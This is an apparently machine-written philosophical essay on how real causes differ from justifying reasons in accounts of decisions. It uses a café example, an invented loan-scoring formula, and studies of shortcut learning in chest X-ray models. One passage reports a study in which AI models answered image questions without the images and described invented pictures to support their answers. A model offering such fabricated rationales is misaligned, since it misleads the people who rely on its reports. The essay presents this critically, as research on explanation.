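# Justifying Reasons and Actual Causes in Accounts of Decisions by People and Machines

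## Justifying reasons, operative reasons and causes

People who make decisions about others often have to explain them. A judge writes an opinion, an employer tells a candidate why she did not get the post, and a bank explains a refusal. They can report what actually led to the decision or give the reasons that support it, and an explanation that does one well may fail at the other. Philosophers of action have studied this difference for more than sixty years. It matters more in practice now that lenders, hospitals and public offices rely on computer models, including black-box models, whose route from input to output people cannot follow.

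An example shows how the terms differ. Ines, who runs a café, refused to give a waiter, Paul, the following Saturday off. Two of his colleagues would be away that day, and the café was usually full. These facts were *justifying reasons*, considerations that count in favour of a decision whether or not the decider acted on them. But Ines wasn't thinking about them. She refused because she wanted to get back at Paul for criticising her in front of a customer. That was her *operative reason*, the consideration on which she actually based the decision. She had also slept for only three hours, and after a better night she would have let the remark go. The bad night belongs in a *causal explanation*, a statement of what brought the decision about, whether or not it speaks in the decision's favour. Tiredness made Ines harsher, but she never weighed it as a point for or against refusing.

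According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), justifying and operative reasons are usually called "normative" and "motivating" reasons, and most if not all philosophers who now write on the subject accept the distinction. Philosophers usually explain a normative reason in T. M. Scanlon's words, as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A consideration can count in favour more or less strongly. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. A person can therefore have a real justifying reason to do something she ought not to do, so having one such reason is not enough to fully justify an action.

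Changing the café story shows how the three concepts differ. If Ines had overlooked the rota and said yes, the reasons for refusing would still have existed, but there would have been no refusal to explain. If she had misread the calendar and refused because she thought two colleagues would be away when nobody was, she would have had an operative reason, but the supposed absences would not have justified refusing. (Some philosophers would say that her honest mistake gave her a reason from her point of view; here "justifying reason" refers to how things are.) If Ines had forgotten Paul's message and never answered it, her forgetting would explain the outcome, although no consideration moved her to it. *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009) describes a similar case, in which Angie misses a party because she forgot about it. Her forgetting explains why she did not go, but it was not a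 reason *for* which she stayed away.

The same fact can be both a justifying and an operative reason. Alvarez uses the example of a nurse who tells Jess to fast because she has an operation the next day. Jess then gives the same fact as her reason for fasting when she turns down a dinner invitation. Alvarez argues that the labels mark roles, and that one fact can fill several of them. The distinction is not needed when a decision-maker acts on the consideration that supports the decision, as ordinarily happens.

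### Acting for a reason and acting in accordance with one

Ines's refusal *accords* with the staffing reason, because that reason supports refusing, but she did not refuse *for* that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce childhood obesity, which is a good reason for it but played no part in her choice. In the encyclopedia's separate entry *Reasons for Action* (2009), Lancelot campaigns for the rainforest only to impress Guinevere, but the campaign may still be well worth supporting.

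A single decision can look the same from outside whether the agent acted for a reason or only in accordance with it. The difference shows in what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Ines would have refused Paul on a quiet Saturday too, and she would have said yes to a waiter who had kept his opinions to himself. Explanations that cite an agent's reasons generally support such claims. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona had he not believed her unfaithful. The test is useful but fallible. Without the grudge, Ines might have looked at the rota and refused anyway, and the grudge would still be what moved her on the day.

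### Davidson's argument

According to the most influential account, the operative reason among several is the one that caused the action. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave this account in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson 2001), when many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus and making the causal view dominant.

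He begins with what it takes to have a reason. A "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a want, a principle, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ines has two such pairs. She wants the café properly staffed and believes that refusing will keep it so, and she wants to get even with Paul and believes that refusing will do that. Each pair shows something that, from her point of view, counts in favour of refusing.

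If giving someone's reason only meant showing that her action was reasonable given her attitudes and beliefs, both pairs would qualify. She had both before she answered Paul, yet she acted on only one. So a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason, and something further must distinguish the reason she acted on. We ordinarily mark this difference with "because". Davidson's example is "He exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it", which may be true of a man who exercises for some other reason. Davidson argues that to turn the first "and" into "because", we have to add that the want and the belief caused the exercise, so the operative reason is the one that caused the action.

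Davidson presents this argument as a challenge. Unless there is a satisfactory alternative, he argues, only the causal reading promises to make sense of the "because". He also allows that causation is not sufficient, since a want might cause an action by some freakish route that we would not call acting on that want. One objection is that causes come with general laws, and nobody can state a law of how people respond to insults. Davidson replies that we seldom have such laws for ordinary causes either. We can see a rock break a window and be certain that it did, without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. He also notes that an agent may be wrong about which reason she acted on, particularly when she has two reasons and one is more flattering.

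The main rival view denies that reasons explain actions in the way causes do. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) is among the books Davidson says he opposes, and other philosophers influenced by the later Wittgenstein held that giving a reason makes sense of an action by describing it more fully. For example, the driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that a driver may have every reason to signal but raise his arm for some other purpose, so describing the action as signalling already assumes what the description was meant to explain. Jonathan Dancy later objected to treating reasons as states of mind, which is what wants and beliefs are. What Othello took to favour killing Desdemona was her infidelity, which concerned her and not himself. If operative reasons were states of mind, Dancy argues, they could never be among the facts that favour an action,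 and nobody could ever act for a good reason. A well-known difficulty for his view is that people act on mistakes. Desdemona was faithful, and something that never happened seems unable to explain anything. Many philosophers resolve this by saying that the supposed infidelity was Othello's reason, while the fact that he believed in it explains what he did.

The dispute matters less for accountability than one might expect, because both camps distinguish having a reason from acting on it. They disagree about what the difference is. Davidson's version applies more easily to machines, because one can ask what caused an output without first settling whether the machine has reasons. *Operative factor* is the neutral term for an input or internal state that actually produced a model's output.

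### What an account is

An explanation becomes an *account* when Ines owes it to someone entitled to ask for it and judge it, rather than offering it to a friend over a drink. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives the definition that fits best here in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

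The definition excludes transparency, which is publishing data for anyone to see. This may give a forum what it needs but involves no scrutiny by anyone in particular. The definition also excludes participation, because people are consulted beforehand, whereas an account comes after the fact. Bovens includes consequences to distinguish being held to account from giving out information at one's own discretion. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers rewards, bad publicity and the work of an ombudsman who can expose a fault but not punish it. He wrote with European public authorities in mind, but the definition is not limited to them.

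The phrase "explain and justify" names two tasks. A single answer completes both when the operative reason is also a good one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's fuller description, in which accountability involves "assigning causality and responsibility" and applying standards to "conduct and reasons given". Neither formulation specifies what the actor owes when the operative reason does not justify the decision but another reason would.

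### A refused loan

An invented case shows the problem in numbers. A lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 40 if the postcode is flagged

Income is in thousands, and the debt ratio is the percentage of an applicant's income that goes to debt payments. The lender approves anyone who scores 550 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 40 and an address in a flagged postcode. Her score is 600 + 80 − 120 − 40 = 520, so the lender refuses her. The lender's written policy permits refusal when the debt ratio is above 38, and the lender cites her debt in its letter to her.

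| Income | Debt ratio | Postcode | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | flagged | 520 | refused |
| 40 | 40 | not flagged | 560 | approved |
| 40 | 38 | flagged | 526 | refused |
| 40 | 30 | flagged | 550 | approved |

Only the top row describes the applicant as she is, and each of the other rows changes one thing about her. She would have got the loan with the same income and debts if her address had been outside the flagged area. In practice, the lender does not turn people away for a debt ratio of 40. Lowering her ratio to 38, where the policy no longer permits a refusal on that ground, would not have helped her, because she would still have scored only 526.

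The lender could fairly point to the bottom row, because debt does enter the formula. It took 120 points off her score, and a ratio of 30 would have got her the loan even with the flagged postcode. So the letter names something that affected the score. But the policy's justification for refusing her would be a ratio above 38. The refusal accords with that reason, but the formula has no threshold at 38, and whether she was over it made no difference to the outcome. If someone at the lender chose the reason to hide the role of the postcode, it is a *pretext*. If a clerk looked up the policy afterwards and copied out in good faith the clause that seemed to fit, it is a *post-hoc rationale*, a statement of reasons composed after the decision.

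Anyone can see the gap in the lender's case because the formula is short enough to check by hand. With a black-box model, the same gap could exist without the applicant or the lender being able to notice it. Has the lender answered for its decision if it gives a reason that would support the refusal, or does it owe the applicant the reason that produced it? If nobody can say what produced the refusal, is a rationale written afterwards an acceptable substitute? Recent work disagrees on this. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, conclude that people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain it, while *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters.

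Most views take one of four positions. The first is that the lender owes the applicant the actual reason, so a letter that leaves out the postcode fails as an account, however sensible the policy on debt may be. Babic and colleagues, and Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) in *All you need is…. justification*, hold that a sound justification is enough, so the question is whether refusing someone in her position is right. A third view, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, takes a system's reasons to be whichever beliefs and aims best predict its behaviour. On that view, the letter is true if "it turns people down for debt" predicts well what the system will do with other applicants. The fourth view, associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that a decision can be accounted for only if it was made by an interpretable model, one whose own rule people can read and check.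 On this view, a simpler model fitted afterwards to imitate a black box cannot account for the black box's decisions.

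## The view that the actual reasons are owed

On the strictest of the four positions, the lender must tell the applicant about her postcode. Its defenders can argue from luck, from what anyone under another's power is entitled to demand, and from the meaning of the word "because".

### Right by luck

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. But he may do this only because a good reputation brings in trade, and Kant thinks honesty for that reason has no moral worth. Kant also thinks the motive matters in practice. If an action conforms to the moral law only because some other motive happened to favor it, the conformity is accidental and precarious, since that motive will produce wrong actions on other occasions.

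Recent philosophers have moved the emphasis from duty to reasons. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. On her reading, Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping right, even though Huck would never offer it as a moral reason. Julia Markovits argues in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010) that an action has moral worth when the agent acts for the reasons that justify it.

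Arpaly and Markovits are asking who deserves credit. Applied to accounts, the argument is about what happens next:

1. A forum asks for an account partly to find out how the decider will treat the next case.
2. How the decider treats the next case depends on what moves her, and not on whatever else happens to support the decision she has already made.
3. So when the operative reason differs from the justifying one, the forum needs the operative reason to know what to expect.

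Someone who believed Ines had refused Paul because of the rota would expect her to say yes on a quiet Saturday. The lender's letter misleads in the same way. Suppose the next applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 35 and an address in the flagged area. The debt policy gives no ground for refusing him, so anyone who trusted the letter would expect him to get the loan. But he scores 600 + 80 − 105 − 40 = 535, and the lender refuses him.

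However, acting for good reasons does not guarantee good conduct later. Markovits holds that an action can be worthy even if the agent would not have performed it in other circumstances. Her example is a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. She thinks the rescue still does him credit. A forum that wanted to rely on him would also need to know that he would put his dog first.

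### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

A decider's record can mislead, as early attempts to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays show. This counts against the reply that the forum can look at the record instead of the reasons. On that view, a model's having been right in thousands of cases seems a better assurance than any account of its reasons.

In 2020 many teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built similar models to find out what the networks relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). They had to build their own because, DeGrave told Physics World, other researchers had published directions for making their models but not the trained models (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

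Like the earlier teams, they took the positive and negative images from different places. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore classify the images by any consistent difference between the sources, such as how someone had cropped or labelled them. They also assembled a second collection, with both kinds of image from one region of Spain, and trained models on each collection.

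DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random infected patient's image above a random uninfected patient's. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored above 0.99 on new images from the collection they had trained on. They scored 0.76 or 0.70 on images from the other collection, depending on the training collection, so they lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

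The researchers then looked for the cause. Radiographs carry small markers showing left and right, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image, the model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of the same size moved the output as far. The infected patient's odds fell too, but the model still classified that image as positive, so it did not rely on the marker alone. The lungs themselves sometimes affected the output, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

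On the original test images the diagnoses were nearly all correct. A radiologist could often have justified them afterwards by pointing to the patient's lungs, but that would not have revealed the problem to the next hospital. Testing on outside data revealed it in this case, but may not always do so. The models also used the way patients had been positioned, and this difference carried over from one collection to the other, so a model can keep some of its score at a new hospital by relying on the wrong feature there too.

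Later work has found the same weakness in newer models and data. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five chest conditions and then covered parts of the test images. For all five, networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs showing. Some of this may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart, for example, lies outside the lungs. The pneumonia results are harder to excuse, because they were near or below chance when only the lungs were visible. Their networks for glaucoma, an eye disease, did little better than chance without the part of the eye that doctors examine, which is closer to what one would hope.

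*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single finding to X-rays that had shown none. Current chest X-ray models then changed their predictions for every other finding tested. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, altered the prediction for hernia. Even in the model least prone to this, an added lung mass raised the predictions for all the findings. Some of the changed predictions may have been correct, because radiologists saw an enlarged heart in at least a third of the images edited to show each of the other conditions. Training a model on edited images as well as real ones largely removed the effect, which suggests that knowing what a model relies on also helps people to repair it.

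A model can have a shortcut available without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes "cue encoding" from "cue reliance", and describes an experiment in which a researcher removed most of the information about the source hospital from one model's representation of tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model had encoded information about the hospital, but diagnosis hardly depended on it. Davidson made the same point about people, who can have a reason without acting on it. To find out whether a machine relied on a factor, someone has to change that factor and see whether the output changes.

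### What people under power can demand

The argument from luck would lose much of its force if deciders were reliable. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, offers an argument that would survive. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a paper he revised in 2023, starts from the fact that companies and governments use computer systems to exercise power over people, and often to govern them, by which he means settling and enforcing the norms of an institution. His argument runs roughly as follows:

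1. Those who govern must use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to use it.
2. Members of the political community must be able to find out whether the last two conditions hold.
3. A justification of the decision bears only on whether the power served a good end.
4. So those who govern must also be able to explain how they reached their decisions, and who reached them.

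Lazar calls the second step a publicity requirement. He supports it by imagining a state that always makes justified decisions but whose citizens cannot discover whether it follows its own rules or has any authority to act. Such a state might be wise and benign, but its citizens could not hold it accountable, and they would not be the equals of the people who ran it.

For officials, acting "in the right way" includes applying rules that people can know in advance, relying on appropriate evidence and treating like cases alike. Australia's Robodebt system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits, and an explanation of how it worked showed that it averaged their incomes under a rule it should not have applied. Lazar also wants protection from "*accidentally* justified decisions". A person who gets the right result by luck has still been at risk of the wrong one. Lazar says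 that we want the powerful to make the right decision for the right reasons.

Lazar also argues from self-government. He thinks a person who bases every decision on a horoscope, and happens to do very well, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. By the same reasoning, a community is less self-determining when its officials act in its name for reasons it cannot learn.

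Accountability calls for another kind of causal explanation that traces what the people behind the system contributed. In the loan case, this means finding out who put the postcode into the formula, who approved it, and who chose the sentence about debt. An account that stopped at "the formula subtracted 40 points" would identify the operative factor but not anyone the forum could question.

Lazar does not go as far as to claim that every applicant must be told the actual reason for her refusal. He thinks officials owe explanations primarily to the political community, that these explanations can often cover a whole system instead of each decision, and that people do not need detailed technical accounts of how inscrutable models work. He also accepts that a person who receives a justified decision will often have no valid complaint against it. It is also not obvious that a private lender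 governs anyone. Lazar counts decisions about creditworthiness as an exercise of power, but his main examples of governing are state agencies and large online platforms.

He also allows that people may reasonably prefer a treatment that works better, but that nobody can explain, to one that doctors can explain. In medicine, he says, researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same thing. These conditions often don't hold elsewhere. A borrower's interests differ from the lender's, and if the lender refuses her, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid.

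### A false "because"

A simpler argument needs no theory of government:

1. "We refused you because your debt ratio was above 38" is true only if her being above 38 helped to bring about the refusal.
2. It did not, since she would have failed at 38 too.
3. So the sentence is false, and it stays false however good a reason for refusing a high debt ratio may be.

This follows from Davidson's point that "because" adds something to having a reason. But in "the refusal is permissible because her ratio is above 38", the word introduces what makes the refusal permissible, not how it came about. Lazar likewise distinguishes a "mere justification", which explains why an act was permissible or impermissible, from an explanation of how and why it occurred. The lender could therefore truthfully write that its policy permits it to refuse anyone with a ratio above 38. But the applicant asked why it had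 refused her, and she would naturally take that sentence as the answer. Courts treat some answers of this kind as pretexts.

Some recent failures of AI models rule out the charitable reading. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On six standard tests the models kept, on average, 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described an image that would lead to the chosen answer, and these descriptions looked no different from those of real images. The answer could be correct and the cited feature could be good evidence for it, but the feature cannot have produced the answer, because the model had no picture. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a similar test with 175 medical questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image.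 GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent, well below chance, because it frequently refused to answer, which on the present argument was better than inventing a reason.

The argument from "because" proves less than its supporters may want. It forbids the lender to present the policy as the cause when it was not, but a lender that said nothing would also comply. To show that the lender must state the actual reason, supporters need the argument from luck, Lazar's argument, or Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires the actor to explain its conduct as well as justify it.

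### Mixed and unknown reasons

One difficulty is that a decision may have no single actual reason. In the second version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sugar-tax case, a government introduces the tax only partly because some of its members own shares in a low-sugar drinks company. One minister might vote for it to improve children's health, another to raise the value of her shares, and a third to end the meeting sooner. Someone who asks for the government's actual reason then seems to be asking for a single answer that doesn't exist.

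Holders of the view can answer that an account of a mixed decision should give the mix of reasons behind it. "Partly because of the shares" is true and informative, and a good justification would leave it out. The lender's formula is also mixed, and its inputs are easy to list. It is harder to say how much each reason mattered to a person, but the forum can learn that a reason played a part without learning exactly how much it mattered.

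The problem is more serious if the decider does not know the actual reasons. Ines might sincerely but wrongly believe that she refused Paul because of the rota. People do misreport their reasons, though how often is an empirical question. Lazar considers the objection that human explanations are "post hoc rationalisations at best" and rejects it as too gloomy about human reasoning. He adds that institutions can explain their decisions without analysing anyone's private motives, by showing which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they presented, and whether they treated like cases alike.

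This reply works better for some of those items than for others. A record that an official presented a rationale does not show that it led to her decision, because she may have written it down after deciding. How she treated similar cases is better evidence. If Ines has given waiters time off on busier Saturdays, the rota probably was not the reason for her decision, even if she believes it was.

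A stricter reply is that not knowing may excuse Ines from giving the actual reason, but it does not make the rota the actual reason. She should say that the rota supports the refusal and that she cannot be sure she refused because of it. A lender that chose a model nobody can explain has a weaker excuse, because it could have chosen differently.

### Good decisions from bad motives

T. M. Scanlon raises a deeper objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), arguing that whether an action is permissible usually depends on the considerations for and against it, not on which of them moved the agent. Someone deciding whether she may do something can normally weigh those considerations without examining her own motives. Given the rota, Ines was entitled to refuse Paul the day off. No other waiter was free, whatever her grudge, so Paul cannot say that she should have agreed. It is then unclear why she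 owes him her actual reason.

Scanlon provides part of the answer by distinguishing an action's permissibility from its *meaning*, the significance it has for other people given the agent's reasons for it. If Paul learns about the grudge, he learns something about how Ines regards him, and he may reasonably trust her less even though the refusal was permissible. He would not learn this from an account that cites only the rota. Scanlon also allows that an agent's reasons sometimes affect permissibility, as in some cases of discrimination. He adds that they can help to predict what the agent will do later, as in the argument from luck.

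The reply from meaning is harder to apply to a machine, because a formula that subtracts 40 points has no attitude to the applicant. The people who put the postcode into the formula may have had a grudge, or they may have copied the variable from an older system without thinking about it. To find out, a forum would need to know the human causes that Lazar asks for as well as the operative factor.

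Even so, the factor can reveal a wrong that does not depend on anyone's attitude. The applicant's debt ratio is above the limit, so the refusal looks permissible when considered alone. But a neighbour just outside the flagged area, with the same income and debts, would get the loan. The lender's policy permits refusing both, so the policy cannot explain why the lender would refuse only one of them.

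## The view that a sound justification is enough

Suppose the lender wrote to the applicant again and admitted that her postcode had lowered her score by 40 points. She would know what had caused the refusal but would still want to know whether the lender was right to refuse her. Babic and colleagues think this is the question that matters, and that a lender can answer it without knowing how its model works.

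They illustrate this with an invented system for allocating donated organs. Its rule, which anyone can read, gives proper weight to all the right considerations but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Patients who found this out would trust the system less. So a complete explanation of a decision can still give nobody a reason to accept it.

### From explaining to justifying

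The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who offers to explain a decision promises the operative reason for it.
2. Nobody can supply that for a black-box model. Post-hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP offer only a *surrogate explanation*, read off a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs.
3. Someone who offers to justify a decision promises only justifying reasons.
4. People can find those by moral reasoning about the decision, without looking inside the model.
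5. So those who answer for a black-box model should justify its decisions instead of claiming to explain them.

Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where these work, but they doubt that such models can replace large models trained on images, text or health records. If they are wrong, the lender has less excuse for justifying a decision instead of explaining it.

A justification makes no claim about what moved the decider, so it can be just as sound when given after the decision. A clerk who looks up the debt policy a week after the refusal is an unreliable source on what caused it, but the timing does not affect whether heavy debt is a good ground for refusing a loan. Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and not her motives.

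Babic and colleagues want justifications for only some decisions. They think a justification would make little sense for each trade by an automated trading system, and that the case for one is clearest where a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For decisions between these extremes, people might get a justification if they applied for one. Having to give a justification makes the decider commit to a position that others can attack, and it shows respect to the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues admit that a justification can also serve merely to placate people, and they do not defend that use.

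### Tom's place in the kidney queue

In Babic and colleagues' main example, an automated system ranks patients who need a kidney, and a patient called Tom asks why he is low in the queue. They would answer by considering how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he stands to gain compared with the other patients. They would also allow for limits that hold whatever the consequences, for instance that his race or religion should never be considered.

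Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 50 Black patients, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and 50 white patients, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The system has put all the white patients ahead of all the Black patients, with Tom at 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place.

But they allow that someone might defend the process instead of the outcome. If coin flips had settled the order, one could argue that the queue was fair even if it looked uneven. They do not choose between the two kinds of justification, and they expect the right one to vary with the setting. A lottery might be the right way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency but the wrong way to allocate kidneys in ordinary times.

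Babic and colleagues also hold that people should write the justifications, because the facts a model is trained on cannot settle which ethical principle should come first. A model might learn what most people believe, but a whole population can agree on something as wrong as slavery. Muralidharan and Savulescu seem to want something different, although Savulescu is an author of both papers. They define justifiability as an algorithm's own ability to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct. A hospital that followed Babic and colleagues would need a person to work out Tom's justification and take responsibility for it.

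### Reasons for the decision

Babic and colleagues count the philosopher Scott Robbins as an ally. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it may do, not on what kind of thing made it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. On his view, a bank may use an opaque model to flag suspicious card payments, since the customer can confirm that a payment was hers. It should not use one to refuse loans, because a refusal needs an explanation.

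However, Robbins wants an explanation to give the considerations that actually contributed to the decision. He imagines making the best available chess move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should rely on his advice about the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might correctly label someone a dangerous criminal, but do so because of his race. Robbins thinks the judge needs to know that the label was based on race so that she can reject it. His view of what the lender must be able to produce is therefore closer to Lazar's than to that of Babic and colleagues. He would direct the explanation mainly to the people using the system, though, because an applicant may not know whether her debt ratio is high enough to matter.

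Both papers use a misbehaving child to show that people who ask "why?" do not want a description of physical movements. In Robbins's example, the daughter answers that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, which is her operative reason whether or not it excuses her. In Babic and colleagues' example, a parent wants to know why a child thought it acceptable to throw a rock at a window. Even that question is about what the child thought at the time, so an excuse made up later would not answer it. Neither example shows that people are indifferent to operative reasons.

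Robbins adds that to judge whether a model relied on acceptable considerations, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, and in that case they could write the rule themselves. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores without knowing how best to combine them, and a model could find the best combination. This is a fair answer, but it depends on the school giving the model no other inputs, and so controlling in advance which factors can affect its output.

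### Publishing the design and contesting the result

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, ask for a justification of the system rather than of each decision. In their example, a stadium plans to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. Under design publicity, the public would learn the system's goal and the limits on it, such as fairness and little disruption. The vendor would also publish how it had turned these into numbers. For example, it might count turning away a harmless spectator as being as bad as admitting a terrorist, and define fairness as equal error rates across groups defined by race and gender. It would then publish the test results and describe the data behind them. Loi and colleagues want this information to let people object to the design, as security experts could if they thought missing a terrorist was far worse than annoying a spectator.

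The stadium would also have to prove that it applied the same system to everyone, which Loi and colleagues believe is technically possible even if nobody can understand its internal rules. They require this because they justify individual decisions by appeal to the system. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they hold that results are just when they come from just institutions that officials apply consistently. A lender that consistently applied a justified design could therefore justify each refusal, even of someone who would have repaid. A hospital that allotted scarce treatment by lot would lose this justification if it made an exception for the head physician's son.

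Loi and colleagues see little value in telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had lived at another address. This *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change, but she can't learn from it whether a lender should judge anyone by postcode. A postcode can stand in for race in a model that contains no information about race, and the harm may then be visible only in the results for whole groups. They also point out that a model may use race to make its predictions fairer, so knowing that race affected a decision is not enough to determine whether the decision was unfair.

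In *Beyond explainability* (2022), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer consider disputes between the decider and the person affected, whereas Loi and colleagues address the public, which can debate a design before anybody complains. Henin and Le Métayer argue that a justification must refer to a norm that is independent of the system, and that people should be able to contest a decision by arguing that it breaches such a norm. The lender could cite its debt policy and show that the applicant's ratio is 40. She could answer with another norm, for example that a lender must treat like applicants alike. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025), Kolarova and Schmude also argue that people need to know the rationale as well as the system to contest a decision. But unless the applicant also knew about the postcode, she would have no reason to think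 that the lender had treated her differently from anyone else.

### Public reason

The demand for justification also has a political version. Rawls held that citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy should settle basic political questions by reasons that all of them can reasonably accept, which he called public reason. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that decisions affecting people's vital interests need such reasons, so organisations should be legally required to be able to explain and justify their algorithms' decisions. People's reasoning is often opaque too, but Maclure replies that court proceedings and administrative reviews make up for its gaps, and that nothing similar exists for black-box models.

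Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, finds two possible claims in this argument. The first is that citizens may demand to know how a model reaches its results. He thinks meeting this demand would keep accurate tools out of hospitals for the sake of explanations that often mislead the people who rely on them. The second is that citizens may demand to know why the authorities allow the tool. Regulators can meet this demand without explaining how the model works. They can cite clinical trials, reviews of safety and effectiveness, and professional guidelines, as they do for drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Da Silva would strengthen these checks where they are weak.

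This is a good answer to the question of which tools to permit, and Da Silva limits his defence to medical tools that have passed rigorous review, particularly the less risky ones. It only partly addresses the applicant's case, because a reason to let the lender use its model is not yet a reason to refuse her. To connect the two, Da Silva would need something like Loi and colleagues' claim that a justified system, consistently applied, justifies each of its results.

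Da Silva, like Babic and colleagues, bases his argument partly on a model's reliability. People have trusted paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it relieves pain, and Babic and colleagues attribute this to trials and to trust in the bodies that approve drugs. Da Silva imagines a medical tool that keeps performing well on varied patients, while a *feature attribution* method, which divides a model's output among its inputs, gives an odd picture of what the tool relies on. He would investigate the oddity and tell patients about it, but leave the tool in use. That seems reasonable if patients do better with it. In lending, however, the parties may also disagree about which grounds are acceptable. The applicant could object to being judged by the postcode even if it predicted missed repayments very well.

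### Can the view find fault with the loan refusal?

If the lender's debt policy is sensible, there is a sound justification for refusing someone in the applicant's position, because her debt ratio is above the policy's limit of 38. If a sound justification is enough, she has no complaint about the refusal, even though her postcode caused it.

A defender can reply that a forum should look at more than one decision, and that no policy on debt can justify refusing her while approving a neighbour who differs only in living outside the flagged area. But that comparison also tests whether the postcode made the difference, so the forum would be investigating the operative factor even if it described the exercise as a review of the justification.

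The outcomes also will not always contain such a pair. Suppose that all the lender's other applicants this month live outside the flagged area and have incomes of 40 and debt ratios of 35. Each scores 600 + 80 − 105 = 575 and gets a loan. The lender has refused the one person whose ratio was above 38 and approved everyone whose ratio was below it. Every decision fits the policy, and nobody could discover the role of the postcode by studying the decisions.

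Tom's queue raises the same difficulty. A system that sorted patients by race could have produced it, but so could a rule of treating the sickest first, since all the white patients are in poor health and all the Black patients are in good health. A random draw could also have produced it, but would put the 50 white patients first only about once in 10^29 attempts, so a hospital that offered this defence would need very good evidence that it had drawn lots. Tom's complaint depends on which process the hospital used. If it treated the sickest first, he might argue that this is a bad rule for kidneys, but sorting by race would wrong him even if a better rule would have put him in the same place.

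Babic and colleagues allow people to justify a decision by its process, so their view still depends partly on what caused the decision. The coin flips can justify the queue only if they produced it. The limit on race has the same effect, because it restricts what may enter the calculation, and nobody can check that by asking whether the result was defensible. Their flu outbreak example goes further. A hospital treats the sickest patients first and turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues say that the policy may stand if the white patients were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital was missing illness in Black patients, so someone has to find out which explanation is true.

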